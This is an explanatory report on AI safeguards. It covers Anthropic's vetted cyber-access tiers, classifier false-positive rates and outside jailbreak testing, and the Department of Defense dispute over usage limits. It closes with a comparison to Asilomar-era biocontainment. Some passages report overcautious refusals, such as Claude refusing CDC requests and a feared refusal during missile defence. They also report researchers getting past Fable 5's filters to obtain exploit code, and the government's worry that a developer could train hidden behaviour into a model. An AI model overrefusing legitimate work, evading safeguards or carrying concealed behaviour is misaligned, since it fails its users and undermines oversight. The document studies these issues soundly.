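Suppose the hospital hires a security firm to find out whether an attacker could reach its patient records. The firm, not the hospital, has to apply, and it needs Red Team Access:

1. An administrator at the firm proves their own identity with a government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie. They also give the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
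2. The firm describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. It attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks and login methods that resist phishing.
3. It supplies evidence of its trade, such as a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, that it advertises testing services, that it employs two certified testers and that it has done recent work for a client.
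4. Anthropic reviews the application. It prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.
5. Once approved, the firm may use Mythos on its own systems. To use it for the hospital, it has to make a separate application that explains how the service runs and names a company officer who signs off. The hospital may receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not send prompts to the model.

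These checks are good evidence that the firm exists and tests computer systems for a living, but weaker evidence about any particular job. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but that confirmation is only the applicant's word. The evidence Anthropic lists for testing firms doesn't include the hospital's permission for this test.

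Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. The applicant must show that it is authorised to test systems of this kind and list what it can't do with Red Team Access.

Users approved for cybersecurity still have the biology filters in place. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the program gives life-science professionals safeguards designed for research and development and keeps all other safeguards on. "Mythos" therefore covers several sets of permitted uses.

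Some companies can use Mythos without joining either scheme. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Enterprise customers get it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. Anthropic restricts the task instead of vetting the person. This restriction resembles discharge software that accepts only a patient number, and it is closer to a true mission than any of the three tiers.

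### Monitoring after approval

Uses such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier, even after approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and people review alerts from its automated systems.

The scheme also tries to keep unapproved people from using approved accounts. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts fixed access keys only if they expire within seven days. After that, it won't accept fixed keys. If a firm exceeds its user limit in Red Team or Specialized Access on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the special access until the firm is back within the limit.

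Data retention is a problem for customers like the hospital, whose prompts contain patient records. It affects ordinary Fable customers too, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and run automated monitoring there. The customer's own staff would normally do any human review. That protects patients' privacy, but it is a poor safeguard if the people misusing the model also review the alerts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention.

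### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI has a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a user who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's benchmark table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model at 61% on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The two labs' scores come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which model is more dangerous or more useful.

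For biology, OpenAI vets institutions rather than individuals. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before loosening any safeguards. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. By contrast, an independent security researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Anthropic's lowest cyber tier.

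### How often the filters are wrong

A filter can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a legitimate one (a false positive). When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly interrupts innocent people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags would be harmless.

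Fable 5's updated classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use one particular method of getting around the safeguards. This is the best-known figure for harmful requests, but Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to stop that method, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all harmful requests that Fable blocks.

When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including for requests the filters were right to block, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flagged harmless coding requests more often. The August update reduced biology interventions by about 85%, and with Fable 5.1, in September, users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Pogorelec reports that interventions fell further with Fable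 5.2, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

If those reductions applied to the same people doing the same work, 100 cyber interventions under the earlier Fable 5 safeguards would have fallen to 16 under Fable 5.2 (100 × 0.4 × 0.4), and 100 biology interventions would have fallen to 9 (100 × 0.15 × 0.6). The real figures may differ, because Anthropic measured the changes on different mixes of products.

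A developer can reduce the number of blocked requests by making its filter more accurate or by permitting more uses, and Anthropic did both. It attributes part of September's fall in blocks to its decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A count of blocks can't confirm Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. Confirming it would require testing the safeguards on requests that experts had already sorted into harmful and harmless.

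Benchmarks also show how much the filters hinder legitimate users, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap too small for most scientists to notice. Both tests probably understate the effect on virologists, whose work falls entirely within the blocked area.

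False positives can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The filters withhold from the public an ability that other models also have, to a lesser degree. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. That difference matters to an attacker who needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, but it will shrink as other developers' models improve.

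### Outside testing

SecurityWeek reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release and found none. A universal jailbreak is a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak.

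"Critical" is the top level of a 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic drafted with industry partners. The scale combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Even if no critical jailbreaks were found, there could still be one at level 3, "high".

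The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the Center's researchers agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong, though this would be better evidence if it came from the Center itself.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1. The outline of Anthropic's technical report in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suggests that the institute did test version 5.2. The outline lists the institute's work under alignment, which concerns how the model itself behaves, and not under safeguards against misuse.

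### A theorem about weaker filters

Fable's classifiers are smaller than the model they guard, which keeps them fast and inexpensive to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear and that the filter is separate from the model.

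The theorem shows that such models and prompts exist, which rules out a general guarantee for filters. Anthropic doesn't offer one, and it considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a particular filter fails on requests that people really send, so it doesn't imply that filters are useless or that anyone can get past Fable's. It also doesn't apply to identity checks, monitoring or closing an account.

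### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. An export-control order issued three days later took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If Anthropic's result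 is right, the order took away a general-purpose model because of something people could already do with its competitors.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A hospital that used Fable to write discharge summaries would have needed another model for nearly three weeks, even if it had not been accused of misuse.

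Nationality is a much cruder test than the ones in the Cyber Verification Program, because it doesn't show what work a person does. Most Fable users never go through the Program's identity checks, and even those checks might not have been enough to comply with the order, since they accept a driving licence, which usually doesn't show nationality.

The government still has a role in deciding who gets the less restricted model. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials. Anthropic has also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. An executive order from the same month describes this kind of access as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*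 (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a durable and transparent process.

### Tiered access and the five misuses

Tiered access does not protect against theft of the weights. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and the classifiers are separate systems on Anthropic's servers, so a thief would get the model without the classifiers. The model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can make it refuse less. The expiring keys and stricter logins should help against someone who steals only a password.

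The hospital can use Fable to rank its patients by expected cost, because the filters screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology, and the ranking involves neither. Even a classifier trained to recognise such rankings would miss the clerk's spreadsheet.

Buyers don't have the model's weights, so they can't retrain it. This is a stronger barrier than any of the protections for open-weight models. It is still possible to train a copy on the model's answers, which is known as distillation, and the copy might have none of the safeguards. Anthropic says people do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and it has made Fable 5.1 harder to copy this way.

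Tiered access is harder to defeat by lying than the other safeguards are. A stranger who tells Fable they are a penetration tester gains nothing if the classifier works as intended, because Fable doesn't do penetration tests for anyone. To get Mythos, they would have to deceive a reviewer who asks for identity documents and professional records. An approved tester can still lie about having permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic might notice this from the retained data and close the account, though perhaps after the damage is done.

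The developer can change the mission at any time without a customer's consent. Anthropic tightened Fable's cyber filters in June, loosened its biology filters in August and permitted vulnerability searches in September. A government can also override the developer, as the June order showed. A separate dispute with the Department of Defense concerns whether Anthropic may restrict the military to the uses it permits.

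## A dispute over permitted uses: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic can tighten or loosen Fable's filters at any time because it controls the servers. It had no such control over the Claude models it supplied to the US military, so it relied on a contract to limit their use. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on removing the last two limits. Anthropic refused, and the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems. One federal court has since ruled against the designation, and another has upheld a parallel designation.

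### Two limits Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those prohibitions in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

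That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons, arguing that it wasn't yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill people. It objected to surveillance partly because existing law, it argued, was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

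The Department held that the law already set the limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the court's order. But the government still rejected any restrictions, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides may have disagreed more about who could restrict the military than about what it should do.

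### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

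Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider boycott.

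The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the California case concerns 10 U.S.C. § 3252, while the case before the appeals court in Washington concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The first is a defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010, and the second is part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security. A win for Anthropic under one law therefore doesn't cancel the designation under the other.

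The government's reasons in the California case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer who has to phone a supplier during an attack could reasonably see the requirement as a veto.

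### Which restrictions survive on a classified network

The California court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training, automated safeguards that monitor incoming requests, and the usage policy. Military use weakens most of them because Anthropic only supplies the model and others run it.

| Restriction | When Anthropic runs the model | On the military's own systems |
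|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic can look for breaches and close accounts | Still binds the customer, but Anthropic can't see how the customer uses the model |
| Refusals learned in training | Apply to every request | Still apply, because they are part of the weights |
| Filters | Anthropic can block requests | Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of prompts, but it can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
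| Shutting off access | Possible at any time | Impossible for Anthropic |

The court calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

Trained refusals are the only technical restriction in the table that still works without the vendor's involvement, and they are imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public-health agency that works on dangerous diseases. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Refusals can also miss a prohibited use. An analyst who asks Claude to match phone locations with home addresses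 doesn't have to mention that the phones belong to Americans, just as the hospital doesn't have to mention the insurer when it asks for a discharge summary.

Stronger technical safeguards would have given Anthropic more control, but they would also have strengthened Michael's case. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, for instance, the Department's machines would have to keep renewing their authorisation, and a custodian could refuse. That would be the real off-switch that Michael feared, and no military is likely to let a supplier hold one during a war.

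### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's own executives gave this evidence, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

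The government's argument changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. As evidence that the security concern was a pretext, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling doesn't require the Department to buy Claude, because the Department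 can drop a supplier through ordinary procurement.

A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force because the appeals court had refused in April to suspend it.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

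On 25 September the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that second designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk under the 2018 act (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that a vendor's ability to influence its model can itself be a security risk.

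The government had set out the technical side of this argument in California. It said that nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads ordinary code. Because the developer trains every new version, it could secretly train one to follow the company's own moral and policy judgements, and the Department might not notice. The developer wouldn't need a connection to the military's network, because the model would already have the altered behaviour when it was delivered. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the appeals court had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic's evidence about access covers only the period after delivery.

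A developer could cause trouble this way without intending sabotage. According to Lawfare, the government is concerned about undisclosed guardrails built into the product. For example, if Anthropic trained a new model to refuse anything resembling autonomous warfare, a missile-defence crew might discover during an attack that the model would refuse their request as autonomous warfare.

Anthropic responds to the risk before delivery by saying that the Department tests each new model on realistic tasks and decides whether to install it. The company also argued that the government had less severe options. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

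The government is right that testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, because a model might misbehave only in situations the testers didn't think of. But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the government had lost trust in Anthropic. A supplier with firm views about military use does have more motive to interfere than an indifferent one. But a supplier planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the clause without objecting.

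The appeals judges didn't have to decide whether Anthropic would interfere. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) summarises the majority's view that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. The wording of the laws may also help explain the different outcomes, since the 2010 law covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute didn't authorise the Department's action.

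The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding while the Department kept expanding its business with the company. The Department acted only when negotiations failed, so the majority concluded that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the contractual limits had also existed for two years without causing trouble, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

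Lin also noted that accepting the clause would not have removed the danger the government described, because a company that had signed it could still tamper with its next model. This is a serious problem for the claim that the contract dispute alone led to the designation. The government's best reply is that it learned from the dispute how far it could trust the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full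 court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the September ruling still stood. The Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

### The terms other developers accepted

The Department has also contracted for Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its competitors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. This is his own account of their position, given in a meeting meant to pressure Anthropic, but his January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts.

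OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei had just lost the Department's business to a rival, so the remark is weak evidence about how well the layer works. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays from Stanford, the privacy researcher Jennifer King writes that OpenAI followed Anthropic in restricting the use of its AI for surveillance because the public strongly disliked that use.

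A developer can accept "all lawful uses" in the contract and still keep some technical control. If OpenAI can update its safety layer or use it to block requests, it has more technical influence over military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, and Michael's argument about vendor control would apply to OpenAI at least as strongly. If the Department controls the layer, the layer can prevent misuse by individual soldiers or analysts but not by the Department itself.

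### Locks whose owner holds the code

The United States already uses coded locks, called permissive action links, on nuclear weapons. It began fitting them in the early 1960s to prevent a crew from arming a weapon without the right code. An early purpose was to stop allied forces or a rogue officer from using American weapons stationed in Europe without the president's approval. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

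The government that owns the weapons also controls the codes to these locks, and the company that builds a warhead has no say in its use, so the locks don't create a conflict between supplier and customer. If the Department held the key to a similar lock on Claude, the lock could stop a thief or a disobedient soldier, but not surveillance that the Department itself had ordered. If Anthropic held the key, it could stop that surveillance, but it could also disable a military system in wartime.

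Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, another contributor to the Stanford collection, compares Anthropic to a company that makes one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft is used in combat. The comparison would be fair if Anthropic held a key, but the usage policy gave it only a right to object and no technical means of stopping a use.

As with other locks, the code shows only that the crew is authorised. Whether the target is lawful depends on the president's orders and the laws of war.

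### Who may define the mission

Zegart argues that an unelected company shouldn't decide how the government defends its citizens. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, makes a more practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He says commanders face uncertainty about a system they depend on if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Both arguments give the military strong reasons to choose another supplier, but they don't show that it should penalise the one it rejects. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, agrees with Zegart that companies shouldn't determine military strategy, but says the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence because its values differ.

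The Department's clause appears to leave the decision to Congress, whose laws determine which uses are lawful, but the executive interprets those laws first, often in secret, and the laws have gaps. Langlotz points out that most people would probably understand "mass surveillance" more broadly than federal regulations do. The rules might stop the government from tracking citizens itself but allow it to analyse similar data bought from a company. King notes that federal agencies already buy such data, and that Senator Ron Wyden has introduced a bipartisan bill to limit the practice. If Congress passed the bill, "all lawful uses" would exclude those purchases for every AI supplier, regardless of Anthropic's policy.

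Anthropic's wording leaves gaps too. Langlotz asks whether a human is meaningfully in control when a fighter pilot switches on an autopilot that makes split-second targeting decisions. Anthropic and the Department could have signed a ban on autonomous weapons and still disagreed about whether it covered that aircraft.

Congress has the best claim to decide what the military may do, because voters can replace its members and its laws bind every supplier. A developer knows more about where its model fails, and it can decline to sell the model for a task it considers unsafe. Michele Elam, a humanities professor at Stanford, also wants civil society, universities and all branches of government to take part. Their participation could produce better laws, but a commander still needs to know who makes the final decision.

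The dispute also shows that protecting against the hospital can conflict with protecting against the developer. If the hospital ran the discharge model on an isolated network, as the military runs Claude, the developer couldn't change the mission by altering the installed model. The hospital could test each new version and keep the old one. But the developer also couldn't see or stop the hospital's ranking of patients, and would have to rely on the contract. If the model ran on the developer's server instead, as Fable does on Anthropic's, the developer could see and stop the ranking, but it could also change the mission by altering the model.

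An independent inspector could reduce this conflict without letting the supplier shut the system off. Claude Gov's monitor already scores the risk of prompts, and Congress could require the Department to show those scores to a security-cleared inspector. The inspector might then discover a forbidden surveillance programme after it had begun, if the monitor had scored the relevant prompts as risky.

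## The Asilomar approach and how it compares

While Anthropic tried to limit what a customer did with its technology, a group of molecular biologists in 1974 asked their own profession to stop some of its research, although no law required it. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and to put it into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces concern about this work to a 1972 plan by the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford to insert DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and nobody knew what would happen if gut bacteria began to carry its genes.

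### The pause and the 1975 conference

In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published an open letter asking scientists to halt two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in the same way. The committee was less strict about ordinary animal DNA, writing that plans to join it to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records.

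Blue and Hogan call this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar to decide whether and how to resume the work. Most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

They agreed that most of the research could go ahead if scientists contained the new organisms. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended matching the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, on a scale of four levels:

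| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from mammals | Gloves, air pressure below that of the surroundings, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
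| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste air and water, rigorously tested bacteria |

The organisers wanted to defer some experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The organisers acknowledged that many of the risk estimates were guesswork. They knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder the bacteria. They therefore recommended strict precautions at first, to be loosened or tightened as evidence came in. Until governments wrote their own rules, the organisers could only urge individual scientists to follow the precautions.

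### A condition of funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the proposals into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed facility. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. Every experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on both scales.

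The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for cloning random fragments of bird DNA. If a researcher first purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, one of the two levels could drop by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Random fragments of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 no bacterium had qualified for EK3, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do this work.

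The guidelines also banned some experiments regardless of containment. Researchers could not release organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment, or give microbes a drug resistance they don't acquire naturally if this could make the drug less useful against disease.

The NIH enforced the safeguards through research grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards and describe the containment. Their institutions certified the facilities, and the NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicants' judgement. Unresolved disagreements went to an NIH advisory committee or office.

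The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) governed only research that the NIH supported. Singer reports that four other agencies, including the Department of Defense, had extended the guidelines to their own grantees by January 1977. The rules were therefore compulsory for most federally funded scientists within two years of the conference. Compliance remained voluntary for privately funded companies, though Singer expected it to be "extensive".

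### A bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory

Asilomar is usually cited as an example of restraint by scientists, but the participants also put a lot of faith in a technical safeguard. Berg and colleagues expected specially weakened bacteria to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and promised to share the bacteria freely.

The standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, already offered some protection and qualified as EK1. It doesn't usually settle in a healthy gut, but it stays alive on its way through and might pass a plasmid to the bacteria that live there.

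EK2 allowed the genetic material on the plasmid or virus to survive outside specially designed laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. The NIH's *Appendix I*, from a later version of the guidelines, keeps the same limit for viruses that carry cloned DNA. It specifies a test under laboratory conditions that imitate the natural environment, so the reliability of the result depends on how closely those conditions match it.

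The expected number of survivors is the number of escaped bacteria multiplied by 10⁻⁸. Singer estimates that a typical laboratory accident involves a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallows 1,000, the expected result is one survivor in 100,000 such accidents. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a 10-millilitre spill could leave 100 survivors and a 10-litre spill 100,000. This helps explain why the guidelines restricted large cultures separately.

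The geneticist Roy Curtiss developed χ1776, a weakened version of K-12 that became the first bacterium to qualify as part of an EK2 system. The strain must be supplied with diaminopimelic acid, threonine, methionine, biotin, and either thymine or thymidine, according to *DSM 3804*, its entry in the German culture collection DSMZ. Diaminopimelic acid is a building block of the bacterial cell wall, and a cell that grows without it bursts. Thymine is a building block of DNA. The patent *Process for transducing Escherichia coli K12 χ1776* describes a bacterium that cannot build its cell wall or copy its DNA outside a carefully controlled laboratory.

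The strain is also sensitive to ultraviolet light, detergents, antibiotics, warmth and the bile salts found in the gut. Several defects are much safer than one because a bacterium can lose a defect by random mutation. Suppose that one cell in a million loses the first defect and one in a million loses the second. If the mutations are independent, only one cell in a trillion loses both.

Some of the same defects made the strain useful in the laboratory. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, explains that the cell-wall mutations make the cells fragile, so researchers can break them open more easily to recover the DNA.

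In *Inability of debilitated Escherichia coli χ1776 to colonise germ-free rodents*, Wells, Johnson and Kan (1978) put the strain into rats and mice raised without any microbes. It had an unusually good chance of surviving there because the animals had no competing gut bacteria and underdeveloped immune systems. Every attempt to establish the strain failed, and they could not grow it from faeces or tissue for up to two months afterwards. This is good evidence that χ1776 would not colonise a patient whose gut bacteria had been killed by antibiotics, but it comes only from rodents, and EK3 would have required tests in humans or other primates.

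χ1776 resembles some of the AI safeguards described earlier. Every descendant inherits the weakness, just as every copy of a model trained on filtered data lacks the same facts. Diaminopimelic acid works a little like a key, but anyone can buy it from a laboratory supplier.

Nothing in the design of χ1776 restricts it to a particular mission. The strain copies a toxin gene as readily as a gene for insulin, and only the guidelines forbade copying the toxin gene. A scientist who wanted to ignore the guidelines could feed χ1776 the nutrients it needs or use a hardier bacterium. Biological containment was a defence against accidents by people trying to follow the rules.

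### Twenty-three principles for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar, which produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Five of the principles cover research, thirteen cover ethics and values, and five cover longer-term issues. Thousands of people have signed them.

The Asilomar principles call for AI systems that are "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". They also state that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". They call on developers to cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety.

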